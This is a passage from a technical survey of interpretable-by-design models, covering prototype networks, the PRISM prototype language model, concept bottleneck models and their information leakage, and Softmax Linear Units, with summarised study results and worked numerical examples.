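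PIP-Net, a later design, makes likeness part of the training objective by altering each picture in two different ways and training the network to assign the same prototypes to corresponding patches. This targets the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found, but only for the kinds of alteration used in training. *DisParQ* (2026) describes a test of PIP-Net and two other methods with 120 people. Half of the questions asked whether the patches assigned to a prototype showed a consistent part. The other half asked people to predict the network's matches, with a 25 per cent chance of guessing right. Each task covered 21 prototypes per method, which is a small sample for judging a whole network.

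A prototype can be useful for classification without resembling the class. *Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulated ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets them exchange information. The manipulated network's prototypes were patches of cars, yet it still classified bird species with 85 per cent accuracy. This is possible because the scoring formula only needs distances that differ between species. If one species is consistently closer to a red car door than another, the door helps to tell them apart. ProtoPNet's rule of projecting each prototype onto its own class prevents this substitution, but it doesn't ensure that a displayed bird patch is close for a reason a person would recognise.

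### Evidence from outside the highlighted region

A second doubt is that the rectangle drawn on the picture may leave out pixels that contributed to the score. Each patch feature depends on a region of the input called its receptive field, which in a deep network is usually much larger than one cell of the 7-by-7 grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the picture to place the rectangle does not account for this difference.

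Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test picture of a bird, they took the most similar prototype and drew its rectangle. They then searched for pixel changes outside the rectangle that would lower the similarity. If all the evidence lay inside, no such change could lower it. In one example, the similarity fell by 75 per cent. They also measured how far the rectangle moved and how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original.

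As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues pass each training picture through the network twice, hiding everything outside the highlighted region the second time, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. They also hide random rectangles during training. They report that this reduces the problem in several existing prototype networks. Their benchmark measures a worst case because it searches for harmful changes. A large drop therefore does not mean that the surroundings contribute as much in an unaltered picture.

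Poor highlighting can also make a network look more biased than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) examined ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. It used a deletion test, which rates a patch as more faithful the more its removal lowers the similarity score. Methods that trace the score back to individual pixels produced more faithful patches than enlarging the similarity grid did. The original rectangles sometimes included background that the network barely used. Better highlighting fixes that without retraining, but it can't help if the network really uses the whole picture.

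Other designs changed the shape of the prototypes. Deformable ProtoPNet divides a prototype into smaller parts that can shift relative to one another to allow for changes in pose. ProtoViT applies a similar idea to transformers, matching prototypes to small groups of neighbouring patches. Both can outline part of an object more closely than a fixed rectangle can. In a transformer, however, every patch feature gathers information from every other patch, so a tighter outline may make the explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

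Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured the effect in *Keeping Parts Honest*. They took trained prototype and part-based classifiers that use transformers and processed each highlighted region without the rest of the picture. On birds, accuracy fell by 40 points for a ProtoPNet with a transformer base, by 48 for a related design called ProtoPFormer, and by 82 for ProtoViT, which left ProtoViT close to guessing.

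Some of these losses could arise because the network was trained on whole pictures rather than isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions, but this recovered only some of the accuracy. Another test replaced one explained part with its average colour and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The existing models still assigned that part 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence, which must have come from somewhere else.

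Their own design, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by construction. It divides an object into up to six parts, processes each one separately and compares it with a learned prototype for that part in each class. It also computes a term for each of the 15 possible pairs of parts, using only those two parts. The class score is exactly the sum of the part and pair terms. Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts and compared the effects with the contributions listed in the explanations. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other methods.

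Across 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer was also more accurate on average than the designs that use the whole image. Its main version uses a very large transformer, while the competitors kept their own base networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. The guarantee covers only the location of the evidence. A term for "head" can't depend on pixels in the wing, but it might still depend on compression artefacts within the head, so Hoffmann and colleagues' objection still applies.

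### What people can do with the explanations

The tests described so far compare explanations with a network's behaviour. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether explanations help people, in a set of studies called *HIVE*. They recruited 950 participants online, 50 for each of 19 studies. They used bird species because few participants would know them, and removed the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

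In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. Two of the methods were prototype networks. The others were GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights important regions, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The figures are percentages, and those for the distinction task cover only pictures that the network classified correctly.

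| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With ProtoPNet, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. They accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which was the largest gap of the four methods but only slightly larger than BagNet's. In the distinction task, people did better with the post-hoc method than with either prototype network, so building the explanation into the network did not make it more useful for picking out the right answer.

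The participants also rated how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarities was 0.06. Hoffmann and colleagues had exposed the same gap between human and network judgments of similarity using noise and compression, but here it appears in unaltered pictures. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, where a negative value would indicate agreement. They found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither significantly different from zero (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). They take this as a sign of the same gap, but a nonsignificant result does not rule out some agreement.

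A complete explanation from either network was too much for participants, so Kim and colleagues showed ProtoPNet's matches without the similarity scores and weights, and asked about only the last two decisions of a ProtoTree, which can use up to ten. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that these simplifications depart from how such networks reach a decision, which is by combining numerical evidence from prototypes of all classes. It also doubts that people can reliably rate something as vague as similarity on a fine scale. Both points weaken HIVE as a test of the networks' full reasoning, but they don't show that the explanations work in practice, because a person who can't cope with the full version will use a simplified one.

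Participants still liked having explanations. On average across the methods, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a driving game. It explained an automated driver's actions by comparing the current situation with typical ones. Two groups of 25 people tried to predict the driver's behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The prototypes helped participants foresee failures, although participants did not report greater confidence overall. Driving may suit prototypes better than bird identification does, because most people can judge whether two stretches of road are alike and what a driver should do on them.

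Researchers often use automatic measures instead, since user studies are slow. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several, including a consistency score, which measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different pictures, and a stability score, which measures whether it stays there when the picture changes slightly. Both scores measure where the match appears, so a transformer prototype could land on the head every time and still take much of its evidence from the wings and background.

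### Letting people correct the prototypes

ProtoPNet's losses do not require prototypes to look coherent to people, so some researchers let people correct the prototypes afterwards. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users look at the patches that activate a prototype and decide whether they show a single thing. If not, they sort the patches into two groups, and the method splits the prototype accordingly. Users in the study then judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the old one. These judgments measure how consistent the patches look to people, but they do not establish that the network uses the property people see in them.

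Removing a bad prototype is harder than splitting one, because the remaining prototypes have to make up for the lost score. Suppose the clay-coloured wing prototype in the sparrow example turns out to respond to a branch. With the negative weights at zero, deleting it lowers the score for the clay-coloured sparrow from 7.00 to 4.61, just below the 4.65 for the Brewer's sparrow, so the prediction becomes wrong. Raising the weight of the clay-coloured head prototype to 1.5 would restore the right answer here but might cause errors on other pictures.

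*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) addresses this by finding a Rashomon set, a large group of ProtoPNets that perform almost equally well. A user who objects to a prototype can then look for another good model that doesn't rely on it, without training a new one from scratch. The paper describes its method as the first to approximate such a set for computer vision. This kind of editing works on the prototypes as the network displays them, so if several carry the same unwanted clue, removing the one that people noticed leaves the clue in the others, much as an unnamed axis can preserve a concept in a whitened layer. *Birds look like cars* describes this redundancy in its manipulated ProtoViT and calls it a well-known issue.

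### PRISM, a language model with a prototype layer

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Copying ProtoPNet directly would require a weight between every prototype and every token, or more than 800 million weights for 16,384 prototypes and GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Their design, PRISM, stores prototypes in the latent space of the final layer and uses the ordinary output matrix to turn them into scores for tokens. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this adds only 26 million.

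At each position in a text, PRISM computes the cosine between the final hidden state z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps the k largest. Call these activations a₁ to a_k and their prototypes p₁ to p_k. The weighted sum of the prototypes approximates the hidden state, and a residual r holds whatever is left:

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_kp_k + r

Multiplying both sides by the output matrix W splits each possible next token's score into contributions from each active prototype and the residual. In a children's story that described fixing something broken, a prototype for common phrases raised the score of "bit" as the next token after "with a little", and a prototype for practical actions raised the score of "help".

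The training loss combines the usual prediction error with a penalty on the residual and two clustering terms. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in the batch, and the other pulls each hidden state towards the nearest prototype. Ley and colleagues leave out projection. They argue that a passage has only one observed next token, although its hidden state represents a range of plausible continuations. A PRISM prototype is therefore the centre of a cluster of passages and need not match any single one, so it is less closely tied to the training data than a ProtoPNet prototype.

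The residual r is defined as z minus the weighted sum of prototypes, so the two always add up to z, and W makes the same prediction as it would from z alone. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would leave the output unchanged if the network recomputed the residual. The prototypes affect the output only if someone changes their contributions while holding the residual fixed. So PRISM's prototypes are not a bottleneck, and the case for them depends on whether training makes the hidden states easier to break down into prototypes and a residual.

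In small models trained on children's stories, Ley and colleagues compared the full method with a version that lacked the clustering terms. Clustering raised the average cosine similarity between a prototype and its nearest hidden state from 0.179 to 0.987, while the prediction loss barely changed, from 1.2435 to 1.2513. The active prototypes also became more specific. For a passage about a birthday cake, the leading prototype favoured "tiger" and "gorilla" without clustering, and "cake" and "pastry" with it. Fitting prototypes to an ordinary model after training gave a cosine of 0.473 at best, so the hidden states themselves had adapted when the model was trained with clustering.

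Removing the residual from the standard version raised the loss by 0.636, and removing the prototypes raised it by 8.076. The predictions on these simple stories therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but the residual also contributes substantially.

PRISM's results vary more when it is compared with ordinary language models. With 1.6 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM averaged 48.95 per cent on seven standard tests, and the ordinary model averaged 48.89. Smaller PRISM models, which used different prototype settings, scored 1.3 to 2.1 points below ordinary models. On a second body of text, PRISM scored 2.35 points lower and needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's result with 10 billion. It also predicted held-out text less well in every comparison with equal data.

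Ley and colleagues also intervened on the prototypes. They used keywords to identify 86 prototypes related to sexual content and subtracted five times their contributions during generation. A second language model rated the amount of sexual content in 50,000 pairs of texts on a scale from 0 to 2. The average fell from 0.668 to 0.154, with almost no change in rated quality. This shows that the intervention controls the output effectively, but it is weaker evidence that these prototypes alone produce the content, because subtracting a contribution once would cancel it, and subtracting it five times pushes the model away from the associated words.

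PRISM can also rank training passages by their estimated influence on a prediction, using records of which prototypes each passage activated. In one test, this was 470 times faster than an established method that uses all the model's parameters, and the two rankings overlapped substantially. The other method is also an approximation, so the overlap does not show that either ranking is right. Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step, because removing a passage from the training data could also change the layers that decide which prototypes become active.

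The prototypes describe only the last step of the model's computation. They can show that a cluster of passages about baking supported the word "cake", but not how the 48 layers before the output matrix in the largest model produced a hidden state near that cluster. Ley and colleagues propose placing prototypes inside those layers too, so that people could trace which earlier prototypes activated the later ones.

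## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The idea is older than deep learning's success with images, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave it its current form. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and adds a training loss that pulls each neuron towards the true value of its concept. The layers up to and including this one form the concept predictor, and the layers after it form the label predictor.

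A concept bottleneck has one neuron for each named concept, and the label predictor receives only those neurons' values. A concept whitening layer, by contrast, also has axes with no assigned concept. If a person changes one value in the bottleneck, the predicted label can change only through that value. Every training example normally needs concept labels as well as a task label. In principle, the predictions should be no more accurate than the concepts allow, but in practice they often are, because the neurons also encode information beyond the concepts they are named after.

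### Three ways of training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits the concept predictor to the true concepts and, separately, fits the label predictor to the answer using the true concepts as its input. The two parts first work together at test time. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then trains the label predictor on its outputs, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

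task loss + λ × concept loss

With λ near zero, this amounts to training an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

They tested all three on two datasets. The first had 36,369 knee X-rays, graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second, also used for ProtoPNet, had photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. In the table, the knee error is the root mean square error in grades, and the bird error is the percentage of photographs misclassified.

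| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knee task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The bottleneck models also predicted concepts more accurately than linear probes on an ordinary network did. Their average concept error on the bird task was about 3 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the probes.

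The base networks are now old, and the bird concept labels varied less than real birds do. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept values, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them.

In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species appeared against one type of background during training and a different type at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test pictures, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against several backgrounds during training, which made the background a poorer clue to the concept than to the species. The researchers caution that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

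### Correcting concepts by hand

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur value and the label predictor will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its label predictor had been trained on true concept values, so the corrected inputs resembled its training data.

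In the bird experiments, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. They assumed that the expert never makes mistakes, so the results are optimistic.

Corrections did not help the main joint model for birds. One possible reason is that the model passes on logits, the unbounded scores from which probabilities are computed. No particular logit means "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A version that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the main model.

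That explanation does not cover a knee model trained jointly with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight. Its error rose slightly when the true concept values replaced all its concept predictions. Its label predictor had evidently learned to use the neurons for something other than the concepts they were named after.

### How a striped wing can reveal the species

Suppose a model has to separate two equally common species that both have striped wings, and its only concept is "wing is striped". The concept's true value is 1 for every picture, so a model that predicts the species from that value alone can't be right more than half the time.

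With joint training, the concept predictor can output 0.91 for the first species and 0.90 for the second. A person reads both as "the wing is striped". The label predictor can then compute

1000 × (score − 0.905)

which gives 5 for the first species and −5 for the second. Converted into probabilities in the usual way, these values put the chance of the first species at 99.3 and 0.7 per cent. The model is right every time.

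The training loss strongly favours this code. If the concept loss is −ln(score), using scores of 0.91 and 0.90 instead of 0.905 for both raises the average loss by less than 0.00002. The same change lowers the task loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.007.

Suppose an expert correctly confirms that the wing is striped by setting the score to 1. The label predictor then computes 95 and assigns every bird to the first species, so accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent.

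The extra information in the score is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c)

the information that the predicted score ĉ gives about the label y when the true concept c is already known. In the example it is 1 bit, which is everything there is to know about the species. A code can also span several concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

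### Which training modes leak

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training knee X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck, one model for each of the ten concepts. They compared each model's error with that of a label predictor given the concept's true value.

| Model | Error with one concept (lowest to highest) | Error with all ten |
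|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With only the tenth concept, the joint model had an error of 0.44, while using the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. One neuron did almost as well as ten, so the concepts hardly constrained the joint model. In joint training, the task loss adjusts the concept predictor directly, and any information about the label that fits into the concept scores reduces that loss.

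Sequential training removes this route, because the concept predictor is fully trained before the labels are used. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that its scores can still leak information. They trained a concept predictor to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then used its two scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The dataset for the odd-or-even task contained no fours or fives and equal numbers of odd and even digits, so the true concepts would have given 50 per cent accuracy. The label predictor reached 69 per cent.

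The scores leaked because they depend on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A seven and a zero are both "not four", but they lie at different distances from the boundary, so they get different scores. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked in the same way, and using more of them increased the leakage.

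Margeloiu and colleagues judged their sequential models to be about as accurate as the true concepts allowed. However, for each of the ten concepts, the sequential model had a lower error than the independent one, by 0.01 to 0.08. Leakage could explain some of this gap, but a label predictor trained on imperfect scores also learns to allow for their errors.

Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning the code. The predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn that scores of 0.91 and 0.90 indicate different species. The scores may still contain that information. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three training methods that achieves the goals of concept bottleneck models.

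Even independent training does not ensure that a concept prediction depends on the right part of the image. When Margeloiu and colleagues traced which pixels affected "wing pattern", they found that pixels across the whole bird did so in both joint and independent models, and "leg colour" did not depend on the legs. They warn that the tracing methods may be unsuited to bottleneck models, but the bird labels would encourage this behaviour. If every crow has the label "black wing", a network can learn to recognise crows by any feature and predict black wings without using the wing pixels.

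### Missing concepts create the pressure to leak

Leakage lowers the task loss most when the named concepts do not determine the label. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset in which three independent numbers were each positive half the time, and the label was whether at least two were positive. They gave a joint model the concepts "first is positive" and "second is positive" and left out the third.

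The label is certain if the first two numbers have the same sign and depends entirely on the third if their signs differ. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the sign of the missing third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Because the three numbers were independent, a score that carried only its own concept would have given 0.5.

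Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score for a list of concepts:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information the concepts give about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the input together give about it. In the example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two concepts determine it half the time, so they supply 0.5 bits. If the input determines the label, the denominator is 1 bit and the score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give.

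Most real concept lists are incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cut the bird concepts to 22. An independent model, which leaks very little, then classified 47.61 per cent of the pictures correctly.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees it. In the striped-wing example, both species would then score 1, so the score would no longer encode the species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the label. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50 per cent with hard ones, as expected.

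Rounding also discards uncertainty about a concept. A bird whose wing is half hidden gets the same 1 as a bird with obvious stripes. The same study recovered some of this uncertainty by running the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounding the scores in each run and averaging over the runs. This raised accuracy on ambiguous data. On the data with irrelevant concepts, it did not bring back the leakage, whereas averaging the soft scores did.

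Hard concepts also perform worse because the concept predictor normally predicts each concept separately. If an unclear picture has a 50 per cent chance of showing fur and a 50 per cent chance of showing scales, separate predictions imply a 25 per cent chance of both, which no animal has. Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one after another, each depending on those before it, so the model can rule out scales once it has predicted fur. They report higher concept accuracy than soft models and larger gains from corrections.

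None of this supplies a missing concept, so Havasi and colleagues add a residual channel, also called a side channel, made up of extra unnamed yes-or-no variables learned during training. At prediction time, a person can use these variables for the best accuracy or average over them so that the answer depends only on the named concepts.

Koh and colleagues had already noted that if a residual channel also carries the wing pattern, correcting "wing is striped" changes only one of the two places where the model stores it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) likewise report that an unconstrained channel raises accuracy but introduces leakage, and they propose three ways to limit the leakage. The extra channel also does not reliably learn the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed third neuron to their model of three numbers, the neuron predicted the missing sign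 with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across trials, and it sometimes held information about the two named concepts.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) replaces each concept's single score with two vectors computed from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the estimated probability of stripes is 0.9, the label predictor receives 0.9 times the first vector plus 0.1 times the second. If an expert confirms the stripes, it receives the first vector alone, which can still carry information about the species after the correction. During training, the method also replaces randomly chosen concept predictions with the true values, which teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections.

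"Concept Embedding Models" reports task accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary networks, and larger gains from concept corrections than standard bottlenecks achieve. However, the models' explanations are incomplete, because a vector labelled "striped wing" can hold many facts about the bird, while the user sees only the probability that the wing is striped.

Another approach is to penalise the surplus information directly. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this by limiting the mutual information between the input and the concepts. It reports the lowest oracle and niche impurity scores of the methods it compared, even after removing a large share of the concepts, as well as higher task and concept accuracy. But a penalty cannot supply the information that missing concepts would have provided, so if the concept list is too short, the model has to either leak or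 lose accuracy.

### Measuring leakage in current designs

Two recent measures separate leakage about the task from leakage between concepts. As *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines it, the concept-task leakage of concept i is

max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

where H(y) is the entropy of the label. It is the share of the label's information that the predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries. In the striped-wing example it is 1. Inter-concept leakage is the surplus information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, scaled by their entropies.

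*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs trained on discovered concepts, with one random seed.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The designs that represent a concept with more than one number leaked roughly twice as much information about the task as the standard bottleneck. The values are averages per concept, and small leaks from many concepts can add up, so a value of 0.05 is not necessarily negligible.

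The energy-based model's leakage score is near zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept predictions don't have to encode extra information. A low score therefore doesn't establish that the label prediction depends on the named concepts.

The formula can also miss leakage in an inaccurate model. Suppose a true concept carries 0.5 bits about the label, and the model's score carries 0.2 of those bits plus 0.3 bits of other information about the label. The score's total is also 0.5 bits, so the measure is zero. The conditional measure I(y; ĉ | c) would detect the leak.

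### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop both the impurity scores and concept embedding models, now argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. On this view, a model whose concept list is incomplete must get other information to be accurate, so designers should try to control where the model encodes it.

Leakage is "benign" if the unnamed part of the representation preserves the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept is in the part that an intervention changes. The striped-wing code is not benign because it stores the species information in the one number that the expert overwrites.

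To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. This added term is high for a model that stores the species in the concept score and low for one that stores it elsewhere. The term does not directly force each concept into its own place, but the hope is that training settles on that arrangement because it is simpler than storing the concept twice.

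The main test used the 22 bird concepts and a bottleneck with a residual channel of 500 unnamed activations. This model reached 73.31 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.61 per cent for the independent model, and the two had almost the same concept accuracy. Correcting concepts improved the model's accuracy, but barely helped models that had large residual channels and lacked the extra term.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models weighted their inputs. For each species, the models shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a model without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the independent one. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its answers, because 500 smaller weights can have a large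 combined effect. The gain of almost 26 points must come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can get far more answers wrong without explaining any more. This argument is persuasive for an expert who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections. It is less persuasive for someone who reads the concepts to check whether the model relies on a false clue, such as the compression artefacts that misled ProtoPNet, because the unnamed activations could encode such a clue. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general.

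### Concept lists written by language models

A language model can write a long list of concepts in minutes, which avoids the cost of asking experts. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes label-free bottlenecks, in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, an image-text model, scores them. A concept's score is usually the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the phrase and the image, and a classifier predicts the label from the scores (*Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks*, 2025).

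Using CLIP to score concepts removes the need for concept labels, but it weakens the link between a concept and the picture. CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so "yellow beak" may score highly because the bird looks like a species that usually has one, even if the beak is out of view. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because Mahinpei and colleagues got useful predictions from meaningless concepts. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough in principle to identify 200 species whatever the eight questions are. One response has been to limit how many concepts can contribute to each decision, which leaves fewer combinations that could identify a species in this way.

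Labels written by language models have a similar weakness. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that earlier methods treat these labels as equally reliable. Their method estimates each label's uncertainty, with a statistical guarantee, and uses it in training. This helps with incorrect labels, but it can't add concepts missing from the language model's list. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are also incomplete.

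### Bottlenecks for text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to large text datasets. Earlier text bottlenecks required querying a language model about every concept in every text. For DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts would have required 266,560,000 queries.

Sun and colleagues instead ask ChatGPT once per class for relevant concepts, then score each text on each concept by the similarity of their vectors. They train a layer with one neuron per concept to reproduce these scores. Negative activations become zero, and a linear layer with few non-zero weights predicts the class. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas labelling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

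After scoring and before training, a step called automatic concept correction sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed that concept for a class other than the text's true class. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SST2 and Yelp contain reviews, and AG News contains news articles.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, uncorrected scores | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
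| Concept bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.70 | 95.34 | 89.72 | 98.43 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model (RoBERTa) | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |

With correction, the bottleneck performs about as well as the ordinary model. Without it, the bottleneck performs worse on three of the four datasets than the baseline that uses language-model labels, even though that baseline had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

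The correction puts information about the class into the concept labels. Suppose a positive restaurant review praises the food but complains of a long wait. ChatGPT proposed "long wait" as a concept for negative reviews, so the correction sets the review's score for that concept to zero, even though the complaint is in the text. The neuron then learns something closer to "long wait in a negative review". To predict such a score for a new text, the network has to estimate the class first, but a bottleneck is supposed to predict the class from the concepts. Rounding the scores or training the concept and class predictors independently would not help, because the leak is in the labels.

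Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most. They report average ratings 1.5 times those of earlier methods. This test would not reveal the problem, because the top texts for "long wait" would be negative reviews that mention long waits, which fit the name. A better test would use positive reviews that also complain about long waits.

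They also built a version that generates text, in which people can adjust concept neurons to steer the output, and a chatbot that detects toxic requests. A complete concept list is much harder to compile for text generation, because the model needs concepts for every subject it might write about. Steerling-8B, a language model by Madsen and colleagues, therefore combines named concepts with a channel for unnamed ones.

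## Language models trained for sparse, readable parts

Some designs make a language model easier to interpret without needing a list of concepts. They limit how many neurons or connections the network can use at once, which makes it harder to store features in superposition.

### Softmax linear units

Researchers at Anthropic tried this by changing one function in the transformer. Each feed-forward block computes a list of numbers x, one per neuron, and usually applies the same non-linear function to each number separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons compete:

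SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ is about 2.7, and the sum over all four neurons is about 114.6. The softmax is therefore about (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024), and multiplying it by the input gives about (1.91, 0.024, 1.91, 0.024). This increases the ratio of the large values to the small ones from 4 to about 80.

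SoLU favours features that are each represented by a single neuron. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the concentrated one into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the spread-out one into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, a step that shifts and rescales the activations to mean zero and standard deviation 1. They trained models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

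At each of five model sizes, the researchers rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without. With 60 neurons in each group, this 9-point gap is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

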